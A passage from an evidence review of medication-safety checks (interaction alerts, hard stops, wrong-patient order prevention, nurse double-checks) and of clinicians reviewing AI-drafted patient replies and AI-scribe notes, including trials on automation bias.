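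A better test is which drugs patients receive. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times, in random order, to software that raised alerts only for drug interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. The 9,887 patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% CI 5% to 18%).

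This trial is the best evidence that tailoring works, but it does not isolate the effect of showing fewer alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, so the other four were apparently getting them for the first time. The main outcome also counted only high-risk combinations, so it would not show any increase in lower-risk interactions caused by dropping the alerts for them.

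The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends much the same approach. It advises hospitals to limit interaction alerts to severe risks and suppress them for drugs in the same order set (a standard group of orders). It also recommends tracking override rates and collecting user feedback. A hospital that tracked only the override rate could mistake the arithmetic effect of removing alerts for success, and would not notice a dangerous order whose alert it had switched off.

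### Filters that learn from past responses

Machine learning could filter alerts by patient as well as by drug. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2024) describes a model trained on two years of staff responses to alerts. The model accurately predicted when users would dismiss particular alerts, based on the patient's characteristics.

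But if doctors habitually ignore a valid warning, a filter trained on their clicks will learn to hide it. The UCSF resident's click would have entered such a filter's training data as another example of an unwanted dose alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that relying on user responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions.

Hiding a few correct alerts may be worthwhile if doctors then act on more of the rest. Suppose a filter at the invented hospital removes 89 of the 99 false alarms and one of the nine correct alerts. Doctors now see 18 alerts, of which eight are correct, and two dangerous orders raise no alert instead of one. If doctors used to act on three of the nine correct alerts, they now need to act on four of the eight to stop more dangerous orders than before. To know whether they do, someone has to examine the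 orders that raised no alert as well as those that did.

In the study reported in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), two pharmacists reviewed the chart behind every prescription on the chosen days and found that the system had missed none that needed intervention. But the validation periods lasted only one to five days and contained few such prescriptions. The system raised an alert whenever the rules or the machine learning model flagged an order, which makes misses less likely but limits how many false alarms it can remove. The paper advises caution about the finding of no missed prescriptions.

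*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware, a commercial machine-learning product, generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the older rules at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If these are rates per alert, as seems likely, MedAware produced about a twentieth as many relevant alerts and about a twelfth as many changes. A hospital that switched off the old rules could therefore be worse off, unless the alerts it lost were trivial.

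The two kinds of system also catch different problems. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. This is good evidence that the new alerts found real problems, but it doesn't show which old alerts a hospital could safely drop.

No randomised trial of a learned filter seems to exist yet. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied a machine-learning alert system prospectively in outpatient care, but without a comparison group. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), a prototype for allergy alerts did better than conventional rules when tested on synthetic patients.

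The same review considers letting such a system edit the allergy record itself, for instance by downgrading a penicillin allergy after the patient has tolerated a related drug. This would remove the cause of the false alarms, but a mistake would affect every later check that uses the record.

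## Hard stops, re-entry and double-checks in drug ordering

A prescriber can dismiss an ordinary drug alert with one click, and usually does. Besides showing fewer alerts, a hospital can block the order, make the doctor type in who the patient is, send the alert to a pharmacist, or require a second nurse to check the drug before anyone gives it. Randomised trials have tested blocking and retyping on thousands of clinicians. Both changed their behaviour, but it is less clear whether they stopped the right orders.

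### Blocking the order

In 2006 Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tried to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic Septra, a combination that can cause bleeding. Strom considered this interaction one of the very few proven to matter. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to a new alert. If one of them ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. To get past it, the clinician had to record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia, or phone the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, called this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get past it, though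 the ways of doing so were deliberately inconvenient. The other clinicians got a phone call from a pharmacist about the combination, as usual.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The trial ended in February 2007, a few weeks early, because four patients in the hard-stop group had received a drug late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but HealthExec quotes Strom as saying the alert "later caused harm". The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously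 better that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It allowed the trial only on the condition that the researchers monitored patients for harm, and without that monitoring the delays might well have gone unnoticed.

Strom attributed the delays to clinicians getting distracted partway through and never calling the pharmacist. A doctor who means to phone and forgets has also not reordered the drug within 10 minutes, so the trial's main result probably includes some of the four delays among its 111 desired responses. The measure also can't show whether the combination was wrong for the patient. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at these hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The 57.2% therefore includes necessary orders that the alert obstructed as well as dangerous ones.

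The 13.5% may also understate what pharmacists achieved. A pharmacist who phones half an hour later can still get the order changed, but the trial's measure would miss that change.

If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, they would have held back about 26 orders instead of 111, so the alert stopped about 85 extra orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether that was worth it depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, and a trial with 342 alerts was too small to measure that well. In the accompanying editorial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital was most concerned about the late antibiotics. Septra is the best drug for some serious infections, and he judged that for those patients the delay was riskier than the interaction.

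One study suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because they were rare, according to TechTarget's report on *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, a review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018). Strom wanted to reserve hard stops for orders that are never justified, such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. That seems right, since blocking such an order would not deny anyone a drug they needed. Most prescribing rules have exceptions, though, and even a softer alert can have unintended effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

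### Asking who the patient is

A hard stop on a pair of drugs does not prevent a doctor from entering a sensible order in the wrong patient's record. Jason Adelman, a patient-safety researcher, wanted to prevent these mistakes, but hospitals had no good way to count them. He developed the retract-and-reorder measure, which he describes in an account for the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits US hospitals. A computer searches order records for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and then places the same order for a different patient. That sequence usually means the clinician picked the wrong patient and noticed the mistake.

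Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. They then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. The first group saw the patient's identifying details when they began an order and had to click once to proceed. The second had to type the patient's initials, gender and age. The third group had neither step.

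Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% CI 0.72 to 0.98), and typing reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.50 to 0.71). According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, typing took 6.6 seconds, or nearly two hours per 1,000 sessions. At the emergency department that paper studied, typing initially took 6.2 seconds, but clinicians who knew the system better took 4.0 seconds. They may have become quicker at typing or been thinking less about the patient.

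The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians notice themselves, so it misses the most dangerous ones. Suppose doctors place 100 orders for the wrong patient and quickly correct 60 of them. The measure counts those 60, and the other 40 may reach patients. If re-entry prevents 40% of both kinds, the measure falls to 36 and the unnoticed errors fall to 24. If re-entry prevents only mistakes that doctors would have corrected anyway, the measure still falls to 36, but all 40 unnoticed errors remain. Adelman's result is the same in both cases. The first is more plausible, since typing a patient's age should interrupt some mistakes that a doctor would otherwise miss, but the trial can't show how many.

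Sometimes the goal is to raise the count. Researchers in Chicago and New York planned to test alerts about the reason for a drug, and predicted that clinicians would catch about 25% more errors. They would have counted this as a success because the alert was supposed to help clinicians notice mistakes, so more catches could mean that fewer mistakes got through.

Later studies tried less demanding ways to prevent the same error. Green and colleagues made clinicians in five New York emergency departments confirm the patient's identity in a window that they could not close for 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each error averted took 1.5 hours of physician time. The Hospitalist reports a reduction of 30% at first and 25% two years later, so clinicians did not learn to ignore the window. But this study also counted errors by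 retract-and-reorder, so each 1.5 hours prevented one error that the doctor would have corrected within minutes, plus an unknown number that nobody would have corrected.

*Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) tested whether limiting clinicians to one open record at a time reduces wrong-patient orders. The researchers randomised 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records and found no reduction with the stricter limit over about 4.5 million sessions. However, clinicians allowed four records placed most of their orders with only one open, so the two groups worked more similarly than the researchers had intended.

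Patient photographs add no time to ordering. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders and reports significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed a photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such an event at a children's hospital system. That matches the effect of re-entry in Adelman's trial, but neither photograph study was randomised, so patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways the researchers' adjustments missed.

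Any identity check also needs details that distinguish one patient from another. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a doctor who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn because the baby's record used his mother's name with a short prefix. Typing the patient's age would probably have revealed that mistake, but it would not help with newborn twins of the same sex who share their initials. Since 2019 the Joint Commission has required hospitals to give newborns distinct names in their records, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

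### Sending the alert to a pharmacist

Hospitals can also change how an alert looks or who receives it. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) compared such designs across 39 articles. Tiered alerts show how serious a risk is, and some systems let doctors continue past the less serious alerts. Role-specific alerts go to the person best placed to judge them, usually a pharmacist, who then advises the doctor. The review excluded hard stops because it examined what prescribers do when they are free to reject an alert.

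Before comparing designs, Hussain and colleagues had to define alert acceptance. Some researchers count clicks in the alert window, while others check the patient's chart for a later change to the prescription. In three studies that used both methods, checking the chart raised measured acceptance from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66%, and from 18% to 47%. A doctor may dismiss a warning and lower the dose an hour later, so override rates based on clicks can make doctors look less responsive than they are. Checking the chart can make them look more responsive than they are, since the doctor may have planned the change anyway. When doctors in one study overrode an alert and said they would monitor the patient, the chart showed evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases.

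In the 22 studies that checked charts, doctors accepted 38.67% of alerts that interrupted them and 61.57% of advice that reached them in other ways. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only measure that seemed to help. Tiering, shortcuts for common corrections and compulsory override reasons showed no clear benefit, so this evidence only weakly supports the popular advice to grade alerts by severity.

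The case for pharmacists rests on four studies. The alerts in those studies concerned matters such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, so doctors may have found the advice more useful whoever delivered it. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists help by filtering out irrelevant alerts, which would be a real improvement, and that doctors find advice easier to take from a polite colleague than from a pop-up. But politeness would also make wrong advice easier to accept, and a higher acceptance rate would not show whether the advice was better or only easier to accept.

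### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. In an independent double-check, each nurse works without knowing the other's answer. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second something that the second is supposed to verify.

Suppose a child needs 150 mg of a drug from a bottle labelled 50 mg/ml, so the correct amount is 3 ml. The first nurse misreads the label as 30 mg/ml and draws up 5 ml. If the second nurse reads the order and the label and calculates the amount alone, the two answers differ and the nurses discover the mistake. If the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks "5 ml, all right?", the second may only confirm that it contains 5 ml.

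*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the procedure. In one, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most drugs and explained in detail how to do them. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double-check, only 36 (1.0%) received an independent one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check, which a record of signatures would have counted as compliant.

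For these doses, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 when the double-check was missing or incomplete. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing, so many were minor. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.89 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.21). Only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also included too few independent checks to show whether those work.

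Double-checking looked better when it was voluntary. It was optional under the policy for another 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked 416 of them, again almost always with priming. With a double-check, they made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would give the second nurse something specific to check. They were also less likely to be multitasking when they double-checked. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but these doses may have differed in other ways that the adjustment missed.

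Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The researchers estimated that this cost the hospital A$2.7 million a year.

*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who ran it doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. The Sydney rate is over 300 times higher, which must mostly reflect how the two studies counted errors.

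Simulations show how a second nurse can miss a mistake. In a randomised simulation, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found the errors researchers had introduced, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group. Some of the second nurses reassured a colleague who was rightly worried. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step with the mistake but did not recognise it as wrong.

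Zhao and colleagues conclude that evidence for double-checking is still insufficient. They attribute skipped checks mostly to interruptions, time pressure and having no colleague available, and recommend saving independent checks for higher-risk situations. Given the Sydney figures, a hospital that wants its double-checks to be independent probably has to require far fewer of them.

### Which errors each check can catch

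These methods compare different things, so a hospital can't simply rank them from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it compares | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop on a drug pair | The new order with the patient's other drugs | That interaction | Wrong doses and most wrong-patient orders | Late treatment for patients who need both drugs |
| Re-entering identity | The patient the doctor has in mind with the open record | Wrong-patient orders | Wrong drugs and doses for the right patient | 6.6 seconds per session |
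| Alert sent to a pharmacist | The order with a rule, then with the pharmacist's judgement | Problems that the rules cover | Problems that raise no alert | Pharmacists' time |
| Independent double-check | Two nurses' separate readings and sums | One nurse's slip in preparing the dose | A wrong fact that both nurses rely on | A second nurse's time |
| Primed double-check | The prepared dose with the first nurse's answer | Obvious slips | A wrong answer that the second nurse accepts | 6.4 minutes of a second nurse's time |

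Re-entry works when the doctor is thinking of one patient but has another's record open, because the details the doctor types don't match the record. It doesn't catch an order for ten times too much warfarin in the right patient's record, because the details match, just as the barcodes did at UCSF. Even a wrong-patient order can pass if the details are visible at the top of the screen, because the doctor may be able to copy them without thinking about the patient.

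Checking that the drug is right for the patient requires a relevant fact about the patient. AHRQ PSNet (2015) describes an alert that prompted doctors to enter a suitable diagnosis for the drug they were ordering. If a doctor ordered a diabetes drug for a patient with no diabetes on record, the prompt would appear whether the doctor had picked the wrong drug or the wrong patient. But such an alert doesn't check the dose. It would not have stopped the 2013 overdose of Septra, because the reason for giving the drug was the same for one tablet as for 38½.

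## Doctors who approve AI-drafted replies to patients

When a language model drafts a reply to a patient, the doctor checks the draft. This reverses the roles in drug ordering, where software checks the doctor's order.

Doctors send the replies through a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to them between visits. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, note that nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal and that the pandemic increased message volume by 157%. Clinicians answer many of these messages in the evening, without extra pay or time, so a tool that drafts replies is attractive. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with portal messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

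### How a draft reaches the patient

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch university hospital in Groningen uses AI to draft replies. One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorts each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then writes a draft using the message, written instructions for that category, and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies and current drugs. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses whether to start from the draft or a blank reply.

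The software requires a review step before the clinician can send the draft. The clinician can edit the text at this step, but can also send it without reading it.

One exchange from the hospital concerned a stool test after a norovirus infection. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks, and the patient should send the sample after that. The doctor used the confirmation step as intended, advising the patient to wait four weeks instead and explaining what might follow if the result was high.

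At UCSF, the doctor's order went through a pharmacist and a nurse before it reached the patient. An AI-drafted reply goes straight from the doctor to the patient, who often can't tell that the advice is wrong, or even who wrote it. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues review, patients could not tell whether a human or an AI had written the message for 76% of the messages.

### Edits that left the error in

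In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common patient questions. Medical Economics lists the errors in four of the replies. One had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with the typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

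According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. Only one physician corrected all four. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited it without correcting the error. Of the 11 to 13 who edited a given faulty draft, only five to seven, or roughly half, corrected the error. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked drafts would therefore greatly overestimate its safety. This mistake is easy to make because record systems log edits automatically, but nobody logs whether a reply was right.

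A doctor can miss such an error while editing the draft. A doctor who shortens a paragraph or adds a friendlier greeting is attending to the wording, and a reply about stomach viruses can be well written even when the diagnosis is wrong. To find the error, the doctor has to go back to the patient's message and think about what might be wrong with the child before looking at the draft. To catch the vaccination error, the doctor needed a fact that wasn't in the conversation.

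Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians could be even less vigilant in practice, where presumably fewer than four drafts in 18 contain a serious error.

The study may also be too pessimistic because the patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them, no real chart to open and no reason to fear the consequences. The sample of 20 physicians was also small. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. And every physician received drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone. Some busy doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without a draft. The simulation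 does show that approval of a draft, even with edits, is weak evidence that somebody found its errors.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Doctors can ignore drafts in a live inbox, and in the first pilots they usually did. These pilots ran in 2023 and 2024, and the models they used, mainly GPT-4, are now outdated. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of drafts at one health system, an average of 20% at another, and 17.5% at a third, where use later rose to 35.8%. The third study also found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This was far below the 35% to 45% in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, though physicians in the simulation were told to work from the drafts.

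Researchers at New York University followed more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the share of clinicians who started from the draft rose from 12% to about 20%. Clinicians who used the draft replied about 20 seconds faster, though some of that difference may arise because they probably choose the draft when the question is simple.

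In Groningen, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and started 58% of them from an AI draft. But more than half of those replies kept less than a tenth of the draft's text. Clinicians made substantial use of the draft in only 227 of the 919 replies, about a quarter. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident when they wanted a blank page. Reporting only the 58% would make the tool look much more useful than it was.

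In the Groningen timing data, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 74 seconds to write their reply, compared with 88 seconds from a blank page. But they took longer to start writing, 53 seconds compared with 34, so the total time was not significantly different (153 seconds with the draft and 157 without).

Other studies found the same trade-off. In a US pilot with 52 primary care physicians, access to drafts increased reading time and reply length but did not change reply time. The New York researchers estimated that when clinicians read a draft, they spend 135% more time reading than they would on the patient's message alone. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but noticed no significant time savings, because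 they still had to verify everything.

Time saved is an awkward target for hospitals because the safeguard, checking the draft against the patient's message, takes up most of the time the draft saves in typing. Savings could grow because the drafts got better or because doctors read them less carefully, and measuring time alone would not show which.

Clinicians may still have good reasons to want the drafts. In one early pilot, reply times did not change, but clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing a reply from scratch.

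### Estimating the edits a draft would need

The largest analysis of these messages is a Dartmouth paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages from 2020 to 2024, together with the replies that clinicians had written. Nobody in the study edited a draft for a patient, because the hospital system did not allow the models to be used on live messages. Dartmouth's July 2026 news article about the paper, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, however, describes it as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and says physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would need to write replies themselves.

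Instead, they used most of the conversations to train models and kept three sets of 300, 100 and 300 for testing. A model drafted a reply to each test message, and a second model, the judge, compared the draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. Anything in the clinician's reply with no match in the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and anything left over in the draft counted as text to delete. The score, between 0 and 1, combines the share of the draft worth keeping with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers.

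The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26. About 20% of its text matched the clinician's reply, and it covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as a 26% reduction in editing. This assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much work as writing one, which probably penalizes long drafts too heavily. On 300 real messages, smaller models that a hospital could run itself averaged no more than 0.14, even after training.

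The best model, which scored 0.26, was about as close to a given clinician as a colleague was. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24. Clinicians differ on what a reply should include; some, for example, add advice on what to do if symptoms get worse, while others think it burdens the patient.

So doctors probably made most of the edits in this analysis to suit their taste rather than to correct errors. This fits the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where physicians edited faulty drafts without fixing the errors. If doctors would rewrite much of a sound reply from a colleague, a high rate of editing is weak evidence that they catch mistakes.

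Models without special instructions or training ask patients fewer questions than clinicians do, which matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while these models did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. The models explained and advised instead, and 89% of their drafts included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea was taking a drug for acid reflux. The model's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

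A missing question is hard to spot because the draft contains nothing false to correct. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, similarly points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognising what is absent. The errors in the simulation's blood clot and sick child cases were of this kind. If drafts typically answer too soon, it would help doctors to decide what they want to ask before they read the draft.

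After the Dartmouth researchers trained models on examples of good replies, 29% of the models' drafts included questions about symptoms. The training made it less common for drafts to omit these questions, but it didn't make the remaining omissions easier to notice.

### Physicians given wrong advice

A randomised trial can measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, which is hard to do in a study of live inboxes. The trials so far have been about diagnosis rather than messages, but two of the four errors in the message simulation were missed diagnoses.

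*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The other half received all six unaltered.

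Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half the cases in the flawed-advice group contained an error, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, scores on the faulty cases were about 28 points lower.

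The other group had correct advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely might have scored lower than that group for lack of correct advice.

Two other trials suggest that wrong AI advice does more harm than correct advice does good. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 US physicians published in 2024, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and did include a group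 without AI explanations. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Together, these results mean that people accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is bad for a confirmation step. This may not hold generally, because the students were novices and the American trial tested a model that is now several generations old.

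These trials also do not show whether training offers any protection. Every participant in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It therefore does not support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, an emergency physician's newsletter (Ashoo, 2026), that the trial found AI training made no difference.

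Experience seems to help more, at least with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, all groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 45.5% for very experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

A follow-up trial changed what physicians saw. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians with AI training who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted in three. The first group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged judgements from three language models. The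 second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light probably worked because it showed physicians where to look. But it is in effect a second review by three other models, and the errors in this trial suited it because researchers had inserted them by hand, which gave the other models a fair chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes an error by itself, the other three might make the same error, and the light would then be green.

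### When clinicians reject bad drafts

The low use of drafts in live inboxes is partly good news, because when a clinician writes a reply from scratch, any error in the draft is not sent to the patient. Clinicians who do use drafts often change the important parts. In the US pilot where reading time rose, examples showed physicians keeping the pleasantries and rewriting the substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit drafts before sending them.

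Specialists reviewing a model's work can also produce better answers than either does alone. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 21 questions about the retina in which replies that specialists wrote with GPT-4 received higher overall quality ratings than those by specialists or models working separately. The specialists also reported saving time. *For the record* cites a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures are far better than the one third in the message simulation. Clinicians who review such notes have usually been in the room with the patient and can compare the text with their own memory, while someone answering a portal message may have only the message.

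Much of the protection in the pilots came from clinicians not using the drafts, and that could disappear as the drafts improve. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a serious error, and clinicians use one draft in five, regardless of whether it is faulty. They then work from 10 faulty drafts. With the detection rate from the simulation, about seven errors reach patients. Now suppose a better model halves the errors to 25, and clinicians like it so much that they use three drafts in five. They work from 15 faulty drafts and send about 10 errors. The model has become twice as reliable, and patients receive more wrong advice from it. (Replies that clinicians write themselves contain errors too, so patients could still be better off overall. None of these studies counted both.)

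Drafts may also become more pleasing faster than they become more correct. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, a large medical records vendor, with drafts from two models that a hospital managed itself. On 51 messages, clinicians rated the hospital's drafts higher and thought they would need less editing. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. Doctors will reasonably use such drafts more often and change them less, and the remaining errors will be in replies that give them less reason to check.

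## AI-written visit notes that later systems read as fact

An AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Checking the note is like checking a drafted reply to a patient, except that a reply has only one reader. The note stays in the record for years, and any error the doctor misses reaches the other clinicians and software that work from it.

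### From speech to a signed note

A 58-year-old woman might see her doctor about a sore knee and mention that her sister is diabetic and takes metformin. In the process *For the record* describes, speech recognition turns the recording of the visit into a transcript that marks who spoke, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. After the doctor reviews and approves the draft, it goes into the patient's record.

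The transcript can be wrong before the AI writes the note. In a test on narrated orthodontic records, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often drops or misreads "mm-hm", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question. At a cardiology clinic that used a scribe in Dutch, the heart drug nebivolol became "patient reports no fun", according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, though most doctors would probably catch that error before signing the note.

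The language model can make mistakes that are harder to spot, because it has to select what matters and identify who it is about. At the same clinic, after a patient talked about their history of cancer, the draft of the cardiologist's note included advice to continue chemotherapy.

In the imagined visit, the transcript is correct, but the draft note lists "diabetes, on metformin" under the patient's own medical history. The doctor is thinking about the knee, reads the paragraph about it carefully, and signs the note.

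### What the signature changes

A doctor may check the paragraph about a patient's knee and only skim the history, but the record keeps one signature for the whole note. Later systems therefore usually can't distinguish the sentences someone checked from those no one read.

If a patient mentions her sister's diabetes, an AI-written visit note may wrongly record the patient as diabetic. Billing software then suggests a code for diabetes, and a summary for the next doctor describes her as diabetic. A heart-risk calculator adds points for diabetes and recommends a statin, and the record system adds a reminder that she is due for a diabetic eye examination. The next doctor sees diabetes in four places and may take them for four pieces of evidence, although they all come from the remark about her sister. A blood sugar test could expose the mistake because it measures the patient's blood instead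 of relying on the note.

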